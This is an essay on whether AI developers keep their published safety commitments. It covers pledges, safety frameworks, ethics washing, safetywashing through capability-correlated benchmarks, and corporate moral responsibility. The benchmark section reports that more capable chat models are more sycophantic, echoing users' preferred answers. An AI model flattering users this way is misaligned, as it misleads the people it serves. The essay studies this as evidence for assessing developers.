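# Performed and enacted responsibility in AI developers' safety commitments

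## What AI developers have promised, and why the promises are doubted

AI developers are companies that build advanced AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Since 2018 these companies have made many public statements about what they will and will not do for the sake of safety or ethics. They have published principles, appointed advisers, signed pledges at governments' request, and written policies that set conditions for stopping work on a model. Any public statement of this kind is a commitment, whether or not anyone can enforce it.

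Governments have relied heavily on such statements. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe that much of the world's AI policy rests on voluntary action by large companies, and they give examples from the White House, the G7 and the international summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

### The forms a commitment takes

The oldest form of promise is a list of principles. In June 2018 Google published seven objectives for AI, including that it should be socially beneficial and avoid unfair bias. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Most of the principles are very general, although Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". An outsider could roughly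 check whether Google kept to the ban on weapons. It would be harder to check whether a product is socially beneficial, because Google promised to go ahead only where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

AI developers sometimes set up an ethics board or an internal safety office as a commitment to safety, and the public takes this to mean that somebody will examine the company's decisions. Google set up an outside advisory council in 2019 and dissolved it within two weeks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves its threat models, which are accounts of how a given capability could lead to severe harm. The rule appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous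 capabilities.

A pledge is a commitment, usually without legal force, that a developer makes to a government or alongside other companies. On 21 July 2023, seven companies made a set of eight pledges to the Biden administration, and these make up most of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed, for instance, to red-team their models, which means having insiders and outside experts attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

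Where these pledges mentioned particular models, they covered only frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The July 2023 definition included only models more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 and anything else then on the market. Read strictly, this exempted any company that trailed the leaders, since it was unlikely to build a model that qualified. When eight more companies signed in September, Wang and colleagues report, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The term is now used more loosely. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, applies it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

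The sixth of the White House pledges was to publish a report, which developers usually call a system card, with each significant new public release of a frontier model. The report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The pledge did not require a report for models that a company kept for its own use, and companies could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if they thought it irresponsible to disclose them. The system card is nonetheless often the main evidence outsiders have of what testing took place.

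A safety framework is much more specific. In it, a developer publishes which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described the design as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, for example in weapons-related biology, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

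A threshold is the capability level that triggers the extra safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 already gave them. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development, whatever the plans for release.

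In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published safety framework. Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR lists Cohere, a Canadian developer, under none of these three features, so a company can evidently have what METR calls a safety framework without promising to halt development or deployment under any conditions.

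The newest form of promise is a framework that the law requires a developer to write. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarised California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) as requiring disclosure, reporting and transparency from developers of large models. The statute also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Anthropic released its version on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect (Anthropic, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). The developer still chooses most of the content. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies a little more, requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one higher than any their model has reached.

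### From principles to laws

Over eight years, the commitments have moved from values towards procedures and, recently, partly into law. Google's 2018 principles and 2019 council came before general-purpose chatbots were a mass product. The White House pledges of July 2023 came eight months after ChatGPT's release; fifteen companies had signed by that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Ten of the sixteen were among the twelve companies on METR's list a year and a half later. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York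 has adopted a comparable statute, the RAISE Act. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary text that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

### The doubt and the reply

The first reason not to take AI developers' safety commitments at face value is that the developers control them. The developer usually writes the rule, decides whether it has kept the rule, bears any losses from keeping it, and may change it afterwards.

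Control over wording matters because a vague rule is easy to satisfy. The White House helped shape the 2023 pledges, yet they are still vague. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight pledges into thirty yes-or-no indicators before scoring companies, because the text gave no criteria for whether a company had done enough. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies promised to red-team their models but not to use the results in any decision. The text does not even require a senior manager to see the findings before approving a release.

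Another reason for doubt is that compliance is hard to judge. When Google published its principles in 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how the company would be held accountable for keeping them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Thresholds based on test results are more definite than values, but they still leave plenty of room for judgement. Anthropic found its own preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution. A less cautious company, judging itself under its own framework, could have decided from the same results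 that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary.

Developers have a competitive motive for doing so, because one that halts gives time to rivals that have not. As Wang and colleagues point out, voluntary measures are also less likely than mandatory ones to move markets and supply chains, so steps that need many firms to act together may fail even when each firm would have been willing.

Google changed its rules in February 2025, when it removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that a spokesperson, asked about the change, pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises. The post did refer to global competition for leadership in AI. The weapons ban had been one of the easiest promises on the 2018 list for an outsider to check. Safety frameworks change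 too, and METR's *Published company policies* counts nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023. Anthropic has in effect conceded that companies can drop their commitments. It welcomed SB 53 partly because the law would keep companies' transparency commitments from being "abandoned quietly", a phrase that appears in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025).

Developers have recently offered to give up some of this control. In September 2026 OpenAI backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their work, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, asked Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, about these proposals.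 Bogen welcomed them but thought that outside testers could not change a company's behaviour unless, among other things, companies were required to fix what the testers found.

Defenders of the commitments can accept most of this criticism and still think it unfair. In July 2023 no federal statute in the United States required developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, so the realistic alternative to a voluntary promise was no promise. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. California's later law, SB 53, built on the published frameworks and capability thresholds that companies had used since 2023. Brookings, the Washington research institute, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments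 into accountability that outsiders can evaluate and enforce. Anthropic, an interested party, also credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months.

There is even a case for letting developers rewrite their commitments. Language models were essentially chat programs when Anthropic wrote its first framework. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, so a company that could never revise its rules would have been testing for the wrong dangers.

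The other half of the reply is that some developers have held back at real expense. Google decided in 2018 not to renew a contract under which the US military used its AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and so gave up what the public would have paid for its strongest model. These decisions are better evidence than any signed commitment, but they don't show that written commitments caused the restraint. Google announced its contract decision days before it published its principles, and both followed a revolt by its employees, so the principles can hardly have caused the decision. And where a written commitment plainly did change what a developer built, the expense was not always high. Anthropic developed new filters for dangerous content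 to meet the standard in its own framework, and it said the safeguards it activated in May 2025 came at "reasonable costs".

The record contains promises that changed a developer's conduct, promises that the developer withdrew when circumstances changed, and restraint that may have had little to do with any promise. These can all look alike on the day of signing, which raises the question of what makes a commitment more than publicity.

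## What it means to perform responsibility rather than enact it

A developer performs responsibility when it signals a commitment but doesn't do enough to fulfill it. It enacts responsibility when it does what the commitment requires, even when that conflicts with its other interests. Both terms apply only to a developer that has signaled a commitment. A company that builds a dangerous model and never mentions safety may be behaving badly, but it isn't performing responsibility, because it hasn't signaled any commitment to safety.

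Performed responsibility is usually called ethics washing. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", advertising a concern for the environment without sufficiently acting on it. In *Expert Comment*, a short essay from the University of Oxford, Harcourt (2026) assumes that most people now know the term. Scholars have been slower to define it. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) found that as of April 2024 the academic database Web of Science listed only 20 English-language documents with the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Fifteen of these defined it, and some cited three other works that also define it.

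Biddle and colleagues fit all these definitions into one schema. Ethics washing is signalling about ethics plus X, where X is an intention or a behaviour that does not sufficiently match the signal. The literature contains four candidates for X. The two behaviours are spreading falsehoods or exaggerations about one's ethics and failing to do what one's stated commitments require. The two intentions are signalling for public relations and signalling to hold off regulation. Failing to meet commitments is the most common, appearing in eleven of the eighteen works. Ten works appear under both a behaviour and an intention, four under behaviours only and four under intentions only. So a reader can't tell from the term "ethics washing" alone whether a critic objects to a developer's conduct, its motives or both.

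### The argument for judging behaviour

Biddle and colleagues adopt a behavioural account: ethics washing is signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. They argue for it briefly. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The definition should help people assess whether an organisation that signals a commitment to ethics is ethics washing.
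2. These people are outsiders, who neither work for the organisation nor have expertise in AI.
3. An assessment should rest on what the assessors can observe.
4. Outsiders can observe an organisation's behaviour but not its intentions.
5. Therefore, for this purpose, the definition should refer to behaviour.

The second half of premise 4 is not in the paper. The argument depends on it, but it is too strong. Intentions sometimes become known, for instance through internal emails or former employees' testimony. Outsiders also miss much of what developers do. Under the White House pledges, a developer could have skipped the tests on a model for internal use without anyone outside noticing. It's safer to claim only that behaviour is usually easier to observe than intention.

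A bigger gap in the argument is that the premises concern evidence, while the conclusion concerns what ethics washing is. A doctor diagnoses measles partly from the rash, but measles is an infection, and a patient with a similar rash from an allergy doesn't have it. Similarly, a critic could hold that bad faith is what makes something ethics washing, and treat behaviour as the best available evidence of bad faith. Biddle and colleagues leave room for this view, saying they have no objection in principle to accounts that mention intentions. Their argument supports the behavioural account as a working definition for outsiders, but it doesn't show that people who use the term to allege bad faith are misusing it.

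The working definition has the advantage of not requiring anyone to settle which values are correct. Two people who disagree about whether military AI is wrong can still agree on whether a developer that renounced it kept its word.

### Four developers and one pledge

Suppose four developers sign the same pledge. They promise to have outside experts test each new model before release to see whether it helps people make biological weapons, and to delay the release until they have fixed any serious problem.

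Alder's managers worry about such weapons, and the company keeps the pledge. Birch's managers have the same worry and hire the testers, but the product teams set the release dates, and the results usually arrive after the launch. Cedar signs to head off a law and has no intention of testing, but its largest customer insists on seeing test results, so Cedar does everything it pledged. Dogwood also signs to head off the law, but it does none of what it pledged.

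| Developer | Behavioural account | Intentional account | Account requiring both faults | Performed or enacted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: sincere and effective | Not washing | Not washing | Not washing | Enacted, if Alder also keeps the pledge when that is costly |
| Birch: sincere and ineffective | Washing | Not washing | Not washing | Performed |
| Cedar: cynical and compliant | Not washing | Washing | Not washing | Neither, so far |
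| Dogwood: cynical and idle | Washing | Washing | Washing | Performed |

On the behavioural account, then, Birch is ethics washing despite its good intentions. This is partly right, because the public believed that experts had checked Birch's models before release, and an unchecked model is just as dangerous when the managers mean well. But most people who hear that Birch is ethics washing will take it as an accusation of deceit, which would be unfair. Biddle and colleagues avoid this by leaving open how ethics washing relates to blame. Anyone who uses their definition should do the same, because it establishes only a mismatch, and a charge of bad faith needs further evidence.

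Real companies can resemble Birch. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which draws on interviews with people who do ethics work inside technology companies, reports that colleagues mostly welcomed these workers' goals. The workers still struggled to get their concerns prioritised, because power in the companies centred on launching products, which their proposals might have delayed. The workers were evidently sincere, but this doesn't show that their employers were, and a company may not be able to have intentions at all.

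The verdict on Birch also depends on what it promised. If it had promised only to commission tests, it would have kept its promise. If it had promised that no model would ever help a terrorist, even Alder might have failed to keep that promise, since good testers can miss things. A promise to act is easier to keep than a promise of a result, so a fair assessor has to establish which one the developer made.

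Cedar poses the opposite problem. Under the behavioural account it has done nothing wrong, and that seems reasonable for now, because the testing gets done. But it gets done only because a customer wants it, and if the customer leaves, Cedar will have no reason to continue. This is why the definition of enacted responsibility mentions conflict with the developer's other interests. Cedar has not performed responsibility, because its conduct matches its signal, but it has not enacted responsibility either, because its pledge has not yet conflicted with its interests.

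As long as the pledge is easy to keep, Alder's record and Cedar's look the same. To tell them apart, an observer needs to find an occasion when the pledge required something the developer had reason to avoid, such as a delay while a rival was about to launch, and see what the developer did. This test looks only at behaviour, as Biddle and colleagues want, but still captures much of what critics care about when they talk about intentions. Such occasions may be rare or may happen out of sight, and until one comes to light, a compliant developer's commitment should be considered untested.

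### Two meanings of "performative"

Critics often call an empty commitment "performative", meaning that it is only for show. Biddle and colleagues use the word this way, as a synonym for "symbolic". The philosopher J. L. Austin had introduced it with nearly the opposite meaning. In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), he observed that some sentences perform an action rather than report it. In the right circumstances, saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet, and saying "I promise" makes a promise. Similarly, a developer that signs a pledge has done something, since it now has a pledge to keep or break. A pledge can therefore be performative in Austin's sense without being mere show.

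Austin rejected the idea that a real promise is an inward act and the words are only its outward sign. Its classic statement comes from Hippolytus, the hero of a Greek tragedy, who says that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. Austin thought the idea sounded profound but gave cheats an excuse. If the inward act were what counted, a bigamist could say that he never meant "I do". Austin preferred the saying "our word is our bond". Someone who promises with no intention of keeping the promise acts in bad faith, but has still promised. So Dogwood can't escape its pledge by admitting that it never meant to keep it.

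Austin called a fault a misfire if it stops the act from happening at all. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a new ship and announces a name, the ship remains unnamed because nobody appointed the passer-by to name it. He called a fault an abuse if it leaves the act in effect but flawed. Making a promise without intending to keep it is an abuse, and so is breaking it later. These two abuses correspond closely to the intentional and behavioural accounts of ethics washing. Birch broke its word but was not insincere, Cedar was insincere but did not break its word, and Dogwood did both. Austin listed the two abuses separately, and it is more useful for a critic to identify which of them a developer has committed than to decide which is the real fault.

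Austin's notion of insincerity also exposes a weakness in many intentional accounts. For him, a promise is insincere if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it. A company can make a promise for good publicity or to hold off regulation and still fully intend to keep it. Doing what a proposed law would require is, after all, one good way to persuade legislators that the law is unnecessary. Nearly every developer that publishes a commitment also wants people to see it. If that were enough for ethics washing, Alder would be guilty as soon as its press office welcomed the pledge. An intentional account should therefore depend on whether the company meant to keep its word, regardless of whether it also hoped to look good.

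### Neighbouring faults

Ethics washing is different from lying, though the two are easily confused. Austin held that an insincere promise is misleading and probably deceitful but not a lie, because "I promise" is neither true nor false. At most, it implies something false about the speaker's intentions. But developers also make statements of fact alongside their promises, and those can be lies. If Dogwood announced that experts had tested its latest model when nobody had, it would be lying as well as breaking its pledge.

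Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is often a better description. According to Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, a liar has to pay attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and he hides this indifference from his audience. What he says may turn out to be correct. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and still be defective because of how it was made. A safety policy would be bullshit if its writers wanted only to sound responsible and never asked whether the company could do what it described. Cedar's pledge is like this, and it came true by luck.

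Frankfurt's description may be too narrow for corporate statements. Lawyers often check these sentence by sentence, so the company may care a great deal about the literal truth of each sentence while giving a false impression of its priorities. Frankfurt's remark that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to fits this case better than his remark about indifference to truth.

Hypocrisy requires a pretence of virtue, and people resent it most when the hypocrite holds others to a standard he ignores. Dogwood would be a flagrant hypocrite if it criticised its rivals for skipping tests. Birch isn't a hypocrite, because its managers believe in the standard and are trying to meet it.

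Another failing is weakness of will, in which a developer means its promise and still thinks it right, but gives way when the time comes to keep it. For example, testers might find a serious problem, and managers might agree that the pledge calls for a delay but release the model anyway because a competitor has just launched. In an honest failure, the developer doesn't give way. It might run every test on schedule and still miss a danger that no expert knew to look for. Birch falls somewhere between the two. Its safety staff fail honestly, but they fail because of the company's own launch calendar, which somebody at Birch could have changed.

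A developer may also withdraw a commitment because it has come to think the commitment was a mistake, without ever having been insincere. This creates a loophole in the behavioural account, because a company's conduct can't fall short of a commitment it has withdrawn. When Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, doing so stopped being inconsistent with its published principles. If assessors compared conduct only with the commitments in force at the time, a developer could avoid ever being caught by deleting each promise just before breaking it. Assessors need to compare conduct with earlier commitments too, and to ask whether the developer was entitled to withdraw them.

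### Safetywashing

AI developers now talk far more about safety than about ethics. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of the articles contained "ethics" or a related word, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. The article that mentioned ethics most announced a new chief compliance officer, and it used the word only because it was in his previous job title at Uber. These counts cover only what OpenAI says and provide no evidence about its conduct, but they suggest that claims about safety are the ones most worth checking against conduct.

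Safetywashing means presenting work or policies as safety progress when they do little for safety or mainly advance capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how this can happen through benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If more capable models get better scores on a safety benchmark anyway, a developer that reports a better score appears to have made its model safer when it may only have made it more capable.

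To find out how often this was so, Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put every benchmark on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the direction, PC₁, in which the models differed most. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues then correlated the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation can range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are identical.

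| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
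| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more closely with general capability than the capability benchmarks typically did with one another (an average correlation of 67.5%). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. But more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon, so a developer could make a larger model look safer by publishing its ETHICS score and leaving out its scores for sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

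Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing, along with researchers' wish to appeal to funders and the habit of treating anything a safety team produces as safety research. They give the example of BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias with ambiguous questions and includes unambiguous ones for contrast. Google DeepMind reported scores on the unambiguous questions as a measure of safety, although those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

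A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer myths may well mislead fewer people, whatever the cause, and Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability can improve some safety properties. But a developer can't use a higher score as evidence of its work on safety if it would have got that score without such work. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers claim to have improved safety only when they have improved it relative to capability.

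The 2024 study used models that are now well out of date, but its main finding has held up in later work. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with their rankings on capability tests than with one another. For example, one question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. These patterns held for models from before and after October 2024. Developers often report no bias benchmark other than BBQ for recent commercial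 releases.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models differently. They don't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have several dimensions. Outsiders still have reason for caution, because a developer can choose which results to publish.

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of test. A separate audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when scoring covered both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted just the safe records a model correctly passed. The benchmark's headline measure, F1, is also flawed because it can give a high score to a program that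 answers "unsafe" every time. Such a program scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. On R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on failures in AI agents, concludes, however, that safety and capability are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable than general gains in capability would have predicted. That extra improvement is good evidence of work on safety, just as a costly delay is good evidence of commitment, because the developer's other aims wouldn't have produced either.

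### How close a match is close enough

No developer's conduct matches its statements perfectly, so distinguishing performed from enacted responsibility requires deciding how close a match is enough. Biddle and colleagues leave this open, but they suggest in a footnote that the answer should depend at least on how far conduct departs from the statements and how much harm the departure could do. A small departure may be mere exaggeration. Overstating the rigour of one's safety tests is more serious, because people may rely on a system that then gets someone wrongly arrested or deported. This extends the familiar idea in the philosophy of science that a claim needs more evidence the more harm it would do if mistaken.

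A developer can keep most of a pledge and still leave out the part that matters most. Suppose that Alder tests nine of its ten models and skips the one with the most knowledge of biology. A count of promises kept would put Alder at 90%, even though testing that model was the reason people wanted the pledge.

Safety benchmarks have a similar defect. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates, while only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the type of request being tested. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hateful or toxic content, so its performance looks similar on both. After the adjustment, the estimated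 exposure was about one query in 100,000 for self-harm and seven in 100,000 for hateful content. The adjusted figures still don't account for how bad each failure would be.

Vague promises raise a different problem. If a developer promises only to build AI for the good of humanity, almost anything it does will fit the promise, so under the behavioural account companies seem to benefit from promising nothing definite. The best reply is that a signal includes what a company implies. Biddle and colleagues note that companies which advertise their ethics usually assert or imply that they do more than the law requires. An assessor can therefore compare a company's conduct with what a reasonable reader would have taken it to be promising. But reasonable readers differ, and a hostile critic can read a grand promise into a modest sentence and then judge that the company broke it. Vague commitments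 will always lead to disputed verdicts, which is a reason to give developers little credit for making them.

The footnote's two factors suggest that an assessor of a specific commitment should start with the provision whose breach could do the most harm. In a safety framework, that will usually be the promise to delay or halt a model. Even a breach of that provision needn't count as performed responsibility if it is brief and the developer discloses and repairs it. But if the developer ignored the provision when it became expensive to follow, no number of published reports and completed training courses would make the match sufficient.

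## Whether a company can be responsible or sincere

When a company releases a model that it had pledged to hold back, particular people read the test results and approved the release. Critics usually blame the company as well, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether that makes sense. The dispute matters for safety commitments because a company's pledge should remain in force after the people who signed it have left. If only human beings can have moral duties, it isn't clear who would then have a duty to keep it.

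### Companies with reasons of their own

The philosopher Peter French defended corporate responsibility in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He started from a corporation's internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of posts and levels, which settles who may decide what, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's own, for instance because it fits established policy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

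1. An agent can be morally responsible for what it does intentionally, that is, for reasons of its own.
2. When employees reach a decision through the decision structure, the structure combines their separate acts into one corporate decision.
3. The reasons for that decision are the corporation's, because they come from its policies and aims. They may differ from the private reasons of everyone who took part.
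4. Therefore a corporation can act intentionally, and can be morally responsible for what it does.

French imagined executives of Gulf Oil voting to join a uranium cartel. If one of them votes yes because he was bribed, he is to blame for taking the bribe. But the bribe isn't Gulf's reason for joining, and the company, not the executive, has joined the cartel.

French's argument is least convincing when a company's practice departs from its organizational chart. A developer's policy may give a safety committee the final decision on releases while everyone inside knows that the head of product decides. If we infer the company's intentions from the chart, we credit it with an intention nobody acts on, but if we infer them from practice, the company's reasons start to look like those of whoever has the most influence. French's account fits a company that follows its own procedures, and it is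 often doubtful that developers do so with their safety commitments.

French also concluded that corporations were "full-fledged moral persons" with the rights of persons, which many readers found hard to accept. Later defenders of corporate responsibility have mostly made weaker claims. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that companies can have duties without mattering in themselves, because they have no subjective experience. On his view, any rights a company has depend on whether granting them serves human beings. So one can hold a developer to its pledge without having to grant it a right to free speech.

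### Group agents and the voting paradox

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the most influential modern version of the argument in their book *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals, guided by those representations. List accepts that even a thermostat can meet this standard. He thinks firms clearly meet it, since economists can't explain what firms do without ascribing aims and beliefs to them.

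Responsibility requires more. List builds on the book's conditions and sets out three. The agent must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and be guided by them. It must have the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to it. It must also have the freedom and control to choose between those options. A developer with a working safety framework seems to meet the conditions on judgement and information, because it has a procedure for deciding when a release would be wrong and test results that nobody else has. Control is harder to establish. List requires that the company could have done otherwise and that its own decision, rather than a fluke, made the difference.

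List and Pettit also had a practical reason for wanting companies to be answerable. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving Zeebrugge, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy "from top to bottom". Yet the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm, because the law focused on individual guilt and the sloppiness lay in the organisation. List cautions that it may be regrettable when no individual is to blame for a disaster, but that doesn't make a group responsible unless it meets the conditions for responsibility.

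List and Pettit think a group can have a view of its own because of a paradox about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a model. All accept the company's safety framework, which says the company must hold a model back if its risk is over the threshold and its safeguards are inadequate, and may otherwise release it.

| | Is the risk over the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Must we hold the model back? |
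|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To reach a coherent position, the board has to overrule a majority on at least one question. It can vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, which means holding the model back although two of the three directors think it needn't. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and release the model, although each condition for holding it back has a majority who think it has been met.

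A board can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In List's example, a court must answer yes to three questions to find a defendant liable for breach of contract, and each of the three judges answers no to a different one. Every judge therefore thinks the defendant isn't liable, but each question gets two yes votes, so voting question by question produces a verdict of liable. A board could face the same situation if its framework added a third condition, such as that engineers can't repair the safeguards before the launch date. List also reports a general result: if a group always follows the majority on logically connected questions, it can't guarantee that its positions will be consistent.

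Safety frameworks have the same logical form as the directors' problem. A company that makes an if-then commitment promises to let its judgments on the premises settle the conclusion. A board that votes directly on release sets that promise aside, even if every director votes honestly. In the table, B would release the model because the safeguards are good enough, and C because the risk is low, but a majority of the board rejects each of these reasons. The company has then broken its framework even though no director reasoned badly. An assessor should therefore find out whether the people who approve releases first decide whether each of the framework's conditions is met and then apply the framework, or just vote on whether to launch.

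Voting on the premises is only a partial safeguard. Director B wants to release the model and can get that result by falsely voting no on the threshold. The board would then reject that premise two to one, and the framework would no longer require a halt. A record of the votes is much more useful when it includes the evidence each director relied on.

### The case for blaming only people

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has long been the leading opponent of corporate responsibility. The argument of Velasquez (1983), in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, has five steps:

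1. Responsibility for an act belongs to the agent in whom the act originates.
2. An act originates in an agent who forms the intention to bring it about and carries out that intention through bodily movements under the agent's direct control.
3. A company has no mind in which to form an intention and no body to move.
4. The people in the company form the intentions and make the movements.
5. Therefore those people, and not the company, are responsible for what the company does.

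The argument depends almost entirely on the requirement of a mind and a body. Someone who already believes in group agents will object that this requirement builds the conclusion into the definition, since it is based on how human beings act and companies aren't human beings. List compares employees to a person's muscles and visual cortex, which contribute to everything she does. We don't hold her muscles responsible, because the action belongs to the whole person. Employees, however, have minds of their own. List replies that if some other agent took over the work of a person's cerebellum, the person would still be the one who acted. That may be right about the cerebellum, but it doesn't absolve employees of responsibility, because they can refuse to do the work and a cerebellum can't.

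Velasquez also sets aside negligence and omissions when he summarises the argument. A broken safety pledge is often an omission, such as a test that nobody ran. In that case, there is no bodily movement to trace. To say whose omission it was, we have to know who was supposed to run the test, and we can learn that only from how the company allocated duties. Even a strict individualist therefore needs something like French's decision structure to find the right individuals.

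Velasquez also argues that calling a company responsible means saying that it deserves blame and punishment, but nobody can punish a company without hurting its members, some of whom are innocent. If a developer is fined, a cleaner may lose her job. This is a good reason to choose penalties carefully, but a weaker one to deny that the company did wrong. A father's prison sentence also hurts his children, and we don't conclude from this that he is innocent.

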